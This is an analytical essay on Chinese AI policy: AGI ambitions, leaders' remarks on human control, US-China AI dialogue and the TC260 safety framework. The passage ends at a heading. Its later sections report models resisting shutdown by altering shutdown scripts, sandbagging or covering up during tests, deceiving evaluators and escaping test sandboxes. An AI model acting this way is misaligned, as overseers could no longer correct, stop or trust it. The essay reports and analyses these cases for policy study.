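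Chan doubts that the term "general AI" means much in the city policies. Most of what Beijing's 2023 measures offer would fit a policy for ordinary AI. Chan also cites a *People's Daily* article from the same year that contrasts general AI with AI built for a single task. But its writer also called general AI "strong AI" and described it as able to carry lessons from one problem to another as people do, which is closer to human-level AI than Chan allows. The "new paths" in the 2023 measures also include robots and brain-inspired systems, so the term covers more than chatbots.

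Many Chinese researchers believe that a machine must act in the physical world to become generally intelligent, and they call such AI "embodied". Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the process they envision. A model learns to handle images and sound as well as language, and then to predict how the world responds to its actions. Engineers then give it a robot body, and it learns from the results of what it does. Zhang Bo, who pioneered this research at Tsinghua University in the 1980s, expects AI to progress from talking with people to acting in virtual worlds, and finally in the real one.

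If these researchers are right, a factory robot is both an application of AI and a source of the data that general AI needs. Officials and scientists can support the same project for different reasons. Qian thinks the state probably funds embodied AI with China's low birth rate and shrinking workforce in mind. State-backed laboratories cite AI Plus to justify research that they hope will lead to general AI.

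Qian finds signs that their ideas have reached the leadership. Zheng Nanning, the professor who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, thinks of general AI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Eleven months later, the Five-Year Plan named general AI alongside robots and agents. Qian also argues that the plan's drafters saw general AI and general-purpose large models as separate things, because they used a different phrase for each. This is a good argument that the half-sentence refers to AGI, but "explore" is still a weak commitment. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in the idea but not convinced that it should drive policy.

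### What the companies say

In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said AGI was certain to arrive and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. He defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, which rules out the weaker meaning of the Chinese phrase for AGI. Superintelligence, in his account, would surpass people and keep improving itself. Wu argued that existing human data would not be enough to reach it and that AI would have to learn from the physical world.

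Huawei planned for superintelligence before Wu did. Hannas and colleagues found that the company had based a five-year investment plan on reaching general AI by 2030 and self-improving superintelligence after that. But according to Qian, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, now argues that China is focused on using AI for practical problems. A company's statements about superintelligence may be a poor guide to its day-to-day priorities.

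Several younger companies have made general AI part of their identity. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin named Moonshot for the ambition of reaching AGI. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, said the company's original purpose was to find out what AGI is, not simply to make money. Zhang said this shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public, when such an aim could also attract investors.

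By 2026 the discussion had moved from general AI to recursive self-improvement as a way of reaching it. In *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with the American company Anthropic in self-improving AI. In September researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions published a five-stage road map for self-improving AI (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*). In the first stage, an AI system carries out improvements that engineers designed. Later it chooses its own upgrades and decides what new information it needs, and in the final stage it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. The researchers expect faster progress in software than in robotics and set no date for the final stage.

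Zhipu has publicly committed the most money to general AI. Jiang (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* that the company was still putting general AI ahead of quick profits in July 2026, during a fall in Chinese technology shares. In September, Zhipu said it would spend about 60 per cent of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system". Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that by November the company's co-founder Tang Jie was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to general AI that also creates new risks for human oversight.

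The other companies have been less explicit about where their work is heading. In August 2026, DeepSeek built software that lets its models carry out long tasks and run code with less supervision, and Moonshot has invested heavily in coding agents. MiniMax said in February that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. It did not describe this as recursive self-improvement, although Qian thinks most engineers would. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take general AI seriously but not superintelligence, although Wu at least talks about superintelligence seriously.

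### Whether company aims are state aims

Johnson cites Wu's speech and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model as signs that the party-state considers general AI attainable and necessary, but both came from companies, so neither can show what the party-state thinks. The official reaction is better evidence, and it has been friendly but not an endorsement. Xi met Liang in 2025. Premier Li Qiang invited MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, to a meeting in early 2026, weeks after the company listed in Hong Kong. Yan, too, speaks publicly about reaching AGI. As Chan observes, a government that wanted to hide such an aim would probably have told executives to stop talking about it.

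A think tank under the industry ministry also discussed AGI explicitly in a January 2026 report, and general AI appeared in the Five-Year Plan two months later. Neither document committed the government to Wu's goal of superintelligence. In October 2026 the party leadership and the State Council issued 19 measures on technology and industry. They called for wider use of AI Plus, breakthroughs in critical technologies, risk monitoring and less speculative or duplicate investment, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. The article uses "super intelligence" throughout only because the Trump administration prefers that name for AI.

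Chinese companies and the state have different roles in AI development. Companies choose how ambitious their research is, and officials tolerate or reward that ambition while asking for products that the rest of the economy can use. OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* ("Self-evolving AI: threat to humanity or public good?"), a Korean commentary, suggests a division of labour in which companies speed up AI development and the state slows it. It is right to separate the two roles but oversimplifies the state's, because the state also funds laboratories and supplies computing power.

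### Chips, money and the case against a race

Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries and services, much as electricity did, and do not aim for AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that most of the government's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, or that current methods would be enough to reach it.

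Chinese experts also tend to think that coming second would be tolerable. At a meeting on AGI at Tsinghua in early 2026, Tencent's Yao Shunyu said that once someone has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. Anyone who believes this has less reason to risk everything to be first. But the belief would be wrong if self-improving AI gave the leader a growing advantage.

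China would also find it hard to win such a race. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, identifies advanced chips and memory as the main limits on Chinese AI in late 2026. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but does not make up for a lack of the best ones. Researchers at Chinese laboratories have less freedom to try new ideas because they lack computing power, and they earn roughly an eighth of American salaries. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted by CNA, estimated that American companies were several months ahead in September 2026.

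The gap in investment is also large. American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope of reaching general AI, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. *Virtual Fireside* reports that by August 2026 the capital spending of seven of the largest was heading towards a trillion dollars, most of it borrowed. Zhipu's $5 billion is half of one per cent of that. The comparison is crude because it sets one young company against seven much larger ones and leaves out richer Chinese firms such as Alibaba. Even so, a state that expected general AI to decide its future could have done much more to close the gap.

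However, the chip shortage does not show what China's leaders want, because a country can want something it does not yet have the resources for. The shortage may also have changed what Chinese researchers believe. Qian suggests that it gives them a reason to favour theories in which robots and factories matter more than the largest computers. China is strong in robotics and manufacturing, and a slower route would leave time for its chips to improve.

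### Telling the two readings apart

Chan proposes three tests of whether the state is racing to AGI, based on chip imports, control of computing power and the release of models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds a fourth test, secrecy, based on a comparison with the nuclear arms race.

| Test | In a state-led race | What analysts saw in 2026 |
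|---|---|---|
| Chip imports | The state lets companies buy as many advanced foreign chips as they can | Officials balanced imports of Nvidia's H200 against support for Chinese chipmakers |
| Computing power | The state takes over or pools company data centres | A long-term plan to connect data centres, with no sign of takeovers |
| Release of models | Companies keep their best models private | Leading companies still released open versions of their most powerful models |
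| Secrecy | Nuclear-style secrecy and technology controls | Rendall and colleagues saw nothing on that scale |

All four results are evidence against a crash programme. They weaken Johnson's argument less, because it does not require one. A government that expected general AI to take fifteen years might well protect its chipmakers now, and it might encourage open models because they help Chinese companies catch up. Better evidence for the two-track reading would be a national target date for general AI, a budget, a responsible ministry, or an order giving scarce chips to research laboratories ahead of commercial services, but the Five-Year Plan contains none of these.

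The state has begun to centralize data, which is weaker evidence that it aims at general AI. In October 2026 it launched National Data Group, a state-owned company that will pool data and share them across industries and regions. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said this would strengthen China's position in AI, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Pooled data would help a general AI project, but they would also help hospitals and factories, and the company has no announced role in allocating computing power.

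In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considered what Beijing might do with a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Beijing might allow a normal release, give ministries and trusted companies access first, or keep the model inside laboratories and ministries, so that outsiders heard only rumours. If it kept the model secret, the visible signs would be indirect, such as a leading company that stopped publishing its best models, or large purchases of chips with no matching commercial service.

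Nobody has found such a project, but this is only modest evidence that none exists, because analysts have missed public ones. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced plans for a general AI platform in the city. Hannas and colleagues were studying this kind of research at the time, and they admit they did not notice the announcement.

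## What leaders and diplomats have said about human control

China's leaders and diplomats have talked about keeping AI under human control since at least 2023, while company founders talk about building superintelligence. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control. Such speeches are good evidence of which words officials can safely use. Once Xi has spoken of losing control of AI, a ministry or a newspaper can do the same without going further than the leadership has. The length of a passage about control and its place in the speech also give a rough idea of how the concern ranks. But speeches don't set tests for companies or penalties for failing them, so they can't show whether anyone enforces the principle.

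### From the Security Council to Davos

At a Security Council briefing on 18 July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, said AI must not turn into a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collected this and similar remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The quotations are reliable, but MIRI chose the remarks that expressed the most worry, so the collection doesn't show how typical they are.

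Zhang (2023), in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, also asked for equal access to AI for developing countries, rules that respect national differences, and a Security Council study of AI in conflict. The Council deals with war, and Zhang mentioned the stop button just after machines that kill on their own, so he may have had weapons in mind at least as much as runaway software.

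Three months later Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China has since used as the basis for its AI diplomacy. He announced it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The following week Zhang (2023) sent the text to the UN Secretary-General and asked for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document.

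In the version of *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, one sentence says developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", make it easier to explain and predict, and use more accurate data. The document gives far more space to the rights of states. It says all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop AI, and nobody should obstruct them with "exclusive groups", technological monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese diplomats regularly use for American sanctions and export controls.

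In November 2023, China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from Britain's AI safety summit. China's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) lists "controllability" alongside safety, reliability and fairness.

Xi's most specific commitment on human control concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 he met President Joe Biden in Lima, Peru, and they agreed that people, not AI, should make any decision to use them. Jagran's Hindi version of a Reuters report (2024) adds that they stressed prudence and responsibility in the development of military AI. The agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a government could accept it without believing that AI will ever become much more capable. The report mentions no way to check compliance, and Reuters did not expect formal arms-control talks soon.

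Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang gave a similar warning at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He said that "reckless competition among countries" would bring on a "gray rhino", a term for an obvious danger that people ignore. In the passage MIRI quotes, Ding wanted rules drawn up under the UN to make AI an Ali Baba's treasure cave and not a Pandora's box. Unlike Zhang, he described a danger that comes from rivalry between governments. A race could tempt developers to skip safety tests. China, which was behind in advanced chips, would also benefit if its main competitor slowed down.

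Six months later, Premier Li Qiang presented a longer programme, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. The White House had released its own AI plan a few days earlier, as ANSI, the American standards institute, noted in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The Chinese plan has 13 points. Most concern the spread of AI, with separate points for industry, computing infrastructure, data, energy and government use, and the tenth covers safety.

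Under that point, the drafters called for risk assessments, shared threat information, emergency response, ways to trace what AI services do, and more research on making AI transparent and interpretable. They named "controllability" as a general aim but dropped the 2023 requirement that AI always remain under human control. The 2025 text was therefore more detailed than the 2023 one about safety management but less specific about who should be in charge.

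### Xi's speech in July 2026

Xi restored the phrase when he opened WAIC on 17 July 2026. The official English text is Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, and Xinhua published the Chinese original the same day. Only a few sentences, spread across the speech, address thinking machines and human control.

| Part of the speech | Main subject | On thinking machines or control |
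|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The history of AI; steam, electricity and the internet | How should people get along with machines that begin to think? |
| First recommendation | Growth, open source, AI in every industry | Nothing |
| Second recommendation | Security | AI should be a trusted tool and always under human control |
| Third recommendation | Cultural diversity | Humanity's common values should shape the values of AI |
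| Fourth recommendation | The UN, common rules, help for developing countries | Nothing |
| China's record | AI Plus, a trillion-yuan industry, laws and ethics | AI must be safe and controllable |
| Help for other countries | A new international organization, training, weather warnings | Nothing |
| Conclusion | The speed of AI and the need for consensus | Measures against loss of control must keep up |

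Xi put growth first, describing AI as a "new engine of world economic growth" and asking governments to encourage open source and use AI in all sectors. Every promise with a number was for developing countries. China would offer them 5,000 training places over five years, bring its AI weather-warning system, MAZU, to 30 countries, and set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Xi gave no figures or deadline for preventing loss of control over AI, and named no institution to work on it.

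The passage on security is firm, but much of it was already policy. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as he had when speaking to the Politburo in April 2025. His phrase "inherent and secondary risks" is another translation of the official "inherent and derivative risks". He mentioned human control at the end of a sentence that also covers abuse and malicious use. Later in the same paragraph, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about countries that restrict technology on security grounds.

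Xi mentions loss of control (*shikong*) near the end. In the English version, he says that with AI advancing so fast, "we must" keep refining measures to prevent it. In the Chinese, he ties precaution more closely to speed. He says that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how far to regulate, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. Taken at face value, this commits China to do more as AI gets better. But "precisely" also implies that regulators should not go too far. When MIRI quoted the English sentence, it cut the part about precise oversight, which made Xi sound more focused on the danger than he was.

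Xi's sentence is strong evidence that the leadership accepts loss of control as a legitimate subject, but he did not explain what losing control would involve. He never mentioned superintelligence, general AI or self-awareness, and *shikong* could cover an AI agent that wrecks a company's records as well as a system that resists being switched off.

The English and Chinese versions also differ on how Xi weighed safety against development. In the English version, he said that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In the Chinese version, he used the standard formula that China gives equal weight to development and security. The English wording makes him sound somewhat more concerned with safety.

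### What "thinking" meant

In the official English version, Xi asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" The Chinese is closer to "When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?" This is the first of four parallel questions. The others are about security when algorithms take part in decisions, governance when technology challenges ethics, and fair access when the gap between countries widens.

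There is some reason to take the words literally. They describe algorithms as already taking part in decisions and the gap as already there, which presents thinking machines as something that exists now. Chinese speakers also normally use the verb for "get along", *xiangchu*, for people who live or work together, rather than for a person and a tool.

But Xi's remark is better read as a figure of speech. He had just marked the seventieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where American researchers first proposed the term "artificial intelligence", and people have talked about machines that think since the field began. He used *sikao*, the everyday word for thinking something over, rather than *yishi* (consciousness) or *ziwo yishi* (self-awareness). A machine can do the kind of reasoning that people call *sikao* without feeling anything.

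His answer is also hard to read as a claim that machines have minds. In the passage on security, he said AI should become a "trusted tool" for humanity. He did not discuss what people owe machines or what machines might want, though he would have had some reason to if he had meant to claim that they have inner lives. His remark about the "values of AI" does not imply inner lives either. It comes in a passage on protecting national cultures, and a developer can give a chatbot values in this sense by choosing its training data and rules.

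The question is still notable because the general secretary asked it, and Chinese officials and editors who want to discuss thinking machines can now quote him. But one word in the speech is too little to show that Beijing believes in conscious AI or expects it.

### How two ministers weigh the matter

After the British summit of 2023, science minister Yin Hejun argued in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine, that "development is the greatest security". On this view, slowing AI down is itself a risk because a country that falls behind is already in danger. Yin called AI the new focus of competition between great powers and warned that bad governance could suppress innovation.

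He wanted "equal emphasis on development and governance", described China's work on research ethics and AI legislation, and spoke well of the British summit. But he wrote very little about the dangers of the most advanced models, which is unsurprising because his ministry exists to promote science.

State security minister Chen Yixin, in a September 2026 essay in the same magazine, was much more worried than Yin, though mostly about how people use AI. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the essay. Chen wrote that hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, which threatens China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also described foreign intelligence agencies using AI to collect state and trade secrets, and Chinese users leaking sensitive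 data by typing it into foreign products.

On cyberattacks, Chen argued that AI makes it faster and easier to find weaknesses in computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that he named two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He also cited the use of AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran as a sign that warfare is changing quickly.

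In nearly all these cases, an enemy of China uses AI that does what the enemy wants, which is a different problem from loss of control. Chen wrote two months after Xi's speech, but China Daily's account of what he wrote contains nothing about AI escaping human control, and Mint also concludes that his argument centred on political security. Xi's words evidently allowed officials to raise loss of control but did not require them to.

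Some of Chen's remedies would help with either problem. The security minister proposed a platform to monitor AI risks and warn of them early, stricter security reviews, closer coordination between departments, and specific laws on AI research and use. He also asked for faster work on chips and basic software, since dependence on foreign technology is a security risk too. The science minister also wants that work to go faster.

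### The United Nations and a new organization in Shanghai

China's diplomacy on AI gives the central role to the UN. In 2023 the Foreign Ministry supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. The 2025 Action Plan made the UN the "main channel" and backed a new scientific panel on AI and a new regular dialogue between governments. China also promoted a General Assembly resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, which the Assembly adopted by consensus.

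China has practical reasons to prefer the UN. Developing countries are a majority in the General Assembly, and many care more about access to AI than about restricting it. Every member also has a seat there, whereas the United States can leave China out of smaller groups. A UN process would therefore probably produce rules that China can accept, but it would be slow, and the UN cannot inspect a private AI laboratory without a state's consent.

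China has also created its own AI cooperation body. Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization at WAIC in July 2025, according to CNBC's *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* (2025). A year later, Xi announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been established in Shanghai. He called it a response to "the call of the Global South" and said it would promote both AI development and governance.

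Xi did not mention any power to test models or investigate accidents. He followed the announcement with the offers of training, regional centres and weather warnings, which suggests that WAICO will focus more on sharing technology than on policing it. A plan for international cooperation on AI, which the central planning agency and several ministries issued the same day, suggests the same. Its eight areas include data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

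### The Washington summit and after

China had also been negotiating directly with the United States. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described misuse by terrorists and criminals as a concern for both countries. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held the first round in September. Economic officials led it because it was part of the two countries' trade talks, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The newspaper also reported that they discussed an arrangement for alerting each other to AI incidents serious enough to affect national security.

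Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. AI is seventh in the Chinese list of the visit's eight outcomes. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives the same terms in English. Neither version defines an incident or limits what AI either country may build.

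The White House used different wording in its fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in The Korea Times article *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because "artificial" sounds fake to him.

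The Chinese list kept the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, *rengong zhineng*. When reporters asked about the difference, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of words, according to Xinhua's *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson did not say that China would use the American term. The summit is therefore not evidence that Beijing has adopted a policy on superintelligence, even though American officials now describe the talks that way.

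Xi's remarks in Washington closely followed his July speech. According to Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks, he called for joint efforts against misuse and for continued human control of the technology. He also said that the two countries should each play to their strengths and not guard against each other. At the welcoming ceremony, he said that they had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and control it well. *Yuyuan Tantian*, a social-media account run by the state broadcaster, interpreted controlling AI well as covering both misuse and loss of control, Lianhe Zaobao reported. It also noted that leaders usually speak only of strengthening cooperation or dialogue in such settings.

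CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI work to China. It reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel could also help in this way, even if neither country slows down. For example, if an AI agent from one country broke into systems in the other, officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before anyone mistook it for an attack.

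Before the leaders' next meeting, Bessent expanded the dialogue's agenda. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the governments had scheduled the next round for 27 November and that the trade negotiators were again preparing it.

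Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Xi repeated that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent gave a more definite account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), saying the leaders had agreed that people should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

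That would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to much of modern warfare. It is unclear whether China accepts Bessent's version, because the line Rediff quotes from Xinhua mentions only security risks and human control in general terms. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted AI regulated for safety, according to United Daily News. He also told NBC that they favoured at least some minimum limits. When the interviewer asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reported for the Hong Kong news site HK01.

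## Safety standards and rules on loss of control

Trump and Xi left the minimum limits on AI undefined in November 2026, but Chinese regulators have been more specific. TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The non-binding framework is the most detailed official Chinese account of how people might lose control of AI and what could prevent it.

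*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI. It described two senses of the term, one in which a machine stops behaving as its rules or owners intend and another in which people lose the ability to manage it. A delivery robot that drives into a river is out of control in the first sense but not the second, because its owner can still switch it off.

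TC260 has used the idea of loss of control (*shikong*) in two senses from the start. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) uses the term for a system in transport or health care that goes wrong after misuse or an attack, and a separate clause covers future AI that tries to take control from people. A Chinese official who mentions *shikong* may mean either sense.

### Who writes the Framework and how it sorts risks

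TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The CAC has guided the project throughout, but the organizations leading the drafting have changed. The national computer emergency response centre organized the work on version 2.0. For version 3.0, the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"), instead names a cyberspace research academy and the CAC's data and technology centre. OhmyNews counts 26 research bodies, universities and companies among the contributors.

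The CAC has a practical reason to update a technical document every year. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the CAC issued rules on generative AI and then became cautious about binding law. The annual updates let it keep its influence in the meantime and change its position more easily than it could with a statute.

In all three versions, TC260 lists risks, sets out technical countermeasures under matching headings, and then adds measures for government and industry and advice for developers and users. Version 1.0 divided risks into inherent risks, which come from flaws in models, data and computing systems, and application risks, which come from how people use them. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, such as lost jobs.

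In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It proposed keeping sensitive data from those fields out of training sets and getting better at tracing what people use AI systems for. A developer could act on both proposals. Other countermeasures are much less useful. For the risk that nobody can explain a model's output, TC260 proposed to keep improving explainability, which restates the problem without saying how to solve it.

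Loss of control is one of many risks in the Framework. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty in version 2.0, and version 3.0 has more on agents and robots. OhmyNews reports that the risks in 3.0 include illegal content that threatens the state's ideology, the erosion of cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. It considers the clause that treats foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI the most notable. That classification is odd, because an American ban on chip sales is not a flaw in a model. It is also older than OhmyNews suggests, since TC260 had already listed export restrictions under inherent risks in 2024.

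### The warning in three versions

Version 1.0 puts the warning about runaway AI last in its list of risks, in a group called "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order. The official English version says "there is a risk" that AI will acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The Straits Times translates the Chinese as saying that such a future cannot be ruled out, which is a weaker claim and makes the committee seem less worried.

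A year later, TC260 extended the scenario in Version 2.0, which says AI might go through a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before acquiring resources, replicating and seeking power. TC260 also gave loss of control more prominence by adding a general principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival, and it raised the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

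In another of these commentaries, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes in version 2.0 because it brought existential risks from AI into policy. Sheehan and Singer, who quote him, value the commentaries for showing how influential scholars read the document, though they are an imperfect guide to what regulators will do with it.

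In version 3.0, some of what TC260 had described as a distant possibility appears as behaviour that developers have already observed.

| Element | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring resources | Future risk | Future risk, after a leap in intelligence | A model may take outside resources and system permissions without authorization |
| Self-replication | Future risk | Future risk | Absent from the preface, principles and model risks |
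| Self-awareness | Future risk | Still listed, according to Geopolitechs | Absent from the preface, principles and model risks |
| Seeking power | Future risk | Future risk | No general claim in those parts; the nearest is unauthorized system permissions |
| Sudden leap in intelligence | No | Yes | Absent from the preface, principles and model risks |
| Recursive self-improvement | No | Not in the scenario as The Straits Times reports it | Preface describes it as already visible |
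| Deceiving evaluators, refusing instructions | No | Not in the scenario as The Straits Times reports it | Yes, among the inherent risks of models |

It is unconfirmed whether TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the wording on self-awareness. The preface, the principles and the clauses on models do not use it, but this shows only that TC260 can now discuss dangerous behaviour in models without raising self-awareness. The committee still classes escape from human control as a derivative risk, and a sentence about self-aware AI would most naturally belong in the later chapter on those risks. It would therefore be premature to report that China has dropped the idea.

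Other state bodies also used the term between versions 2.0 and 3.0. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the research group Concordia AI. CAICT gave self-awareness and loss of control in general AI a "medium-low priority" because it thought the harm could be very severe but was unlikely soon. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher because they already happen, though they are less serious.

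A later issue of AI Safety in China reports that CAICT nevertheless added self-awareness to its safety benchmark in February 2026, alongside deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The two decisions are compatible, because a think tank can consider a danger remote and still want a test for it. Such a test would measure different things depending on how "self-awareness" is defined. CAICT's own example is agents that talk to each other in a non-human language, which does not require a machine to feel anything.

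### What version 3.0 says models already do

The new clause on models is much more concrete than the old sentence about seizing control. TC260 writes that a model pursuing a task may break rules, take permissions it wasn't given, get around safety controls, deceive its testers, hide its capabilities or refuse a user's instructions. It now classes these behaviors as inherent risks, in the same group as hallucination.

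In a boxed note, TC260 describes three kinds of cases, attributing them to industry reports. Some models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue the task. Some recognized that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a better evaluation. Others exploited weaknesses in the test environment to break out and enter real outside systems to raise their scores. The last description fits incidents such as the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.

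None of these models needed self-awareness or a sudden leap in intelligence to behave as they did. Those in the third group were pursuing a test score. Version 1.0 described a machine seeking power, but these models did what their developers trained them to do, by means the developers did not intend. This is close to what Western researchers call a failure of alignment, in which an AI system does not pursue the aims its developers meant it to have. TC260 also says directly that insufficient safety alignment in training can leave a model unable to absorb safety rules.

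After Xi's July speech, DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* found it unclear whether China's leaders worried about alignment in this sense. It cited Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" as a possible clue, since an inherent risk could include a model that behaves unpredictably. Two months later TC260 made that connection explicit, which shows that the regulator's technical advisers worry about alignment, and the regulator probably does too. A CAC official, Wang Lihong, had warned on 1 September that frontier models might bypass test environments and attack real production systems, as the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Politburo's concern could still be vaguer.

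TC260 also connects loss of control to cyberattacks. Its chapter on applications describes an agent with a legitimate task that independently forms the intention to attack a system because an attack would help it finish. The committee writes that, in severe cases, this could cause large-scale security incidents without warning. In 2024, loss of control had one sentence near the end of the list. It now comes up in all three classes of risk, as a flaw in models, as a danger when people deploy agents and as an effect on humanity as a whole.

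### Self-improvement and the "first task"

TC260 warns about recursive self-improvement in the preface to version 3.0. It says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models and algorithms learn, optimize and improve themselves. It asks whether the speed and direction of this progress might exceed what people can predict and control, and says this question needs attention and vigilance.

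This statement is striking for an official Chinese document, and it is stronger than the wording about a future leap because TC260 presents the acceleration as already under way. The committee had good reason to do so, since Chinese companies and researchers were by then working openly on self-improving AI. But in the preface TC260 calls only for attention and sets no threshold at which a laboratory should slow down or stop.

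On the next page, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first task" (*diyi yaowu*), a stock party phrase for the top priority. The same sentence repeats the usual formula on development and security and makes preventing risk the "starting point" of the work.

The "first task" is consistent with version 1.0, which also called for prioritizing the innovative development of AI and made risk prevention the starting point. In 2024, the first principle called for timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 version adds threats to human survival and development. It also goes further than version 1.0 by calling for work on agreed guidelines for catastrophic risks from AI, though this is still a call for study.

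The same principle also allows for errors. New products can go through a regulatory "sandbox", a controlled trial in which officials relax some rules and watch the results. OhmyNews reports that the sandboxes in version 3.0 have entry conditions for each field and conditions for exempting participants from liability. This is a reasonable way to try out a hospital scheduling system, but it is less reassuring for a model that might break out of its test environment, because the first error could already be serious.

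### How the countermeasures are supposed to work

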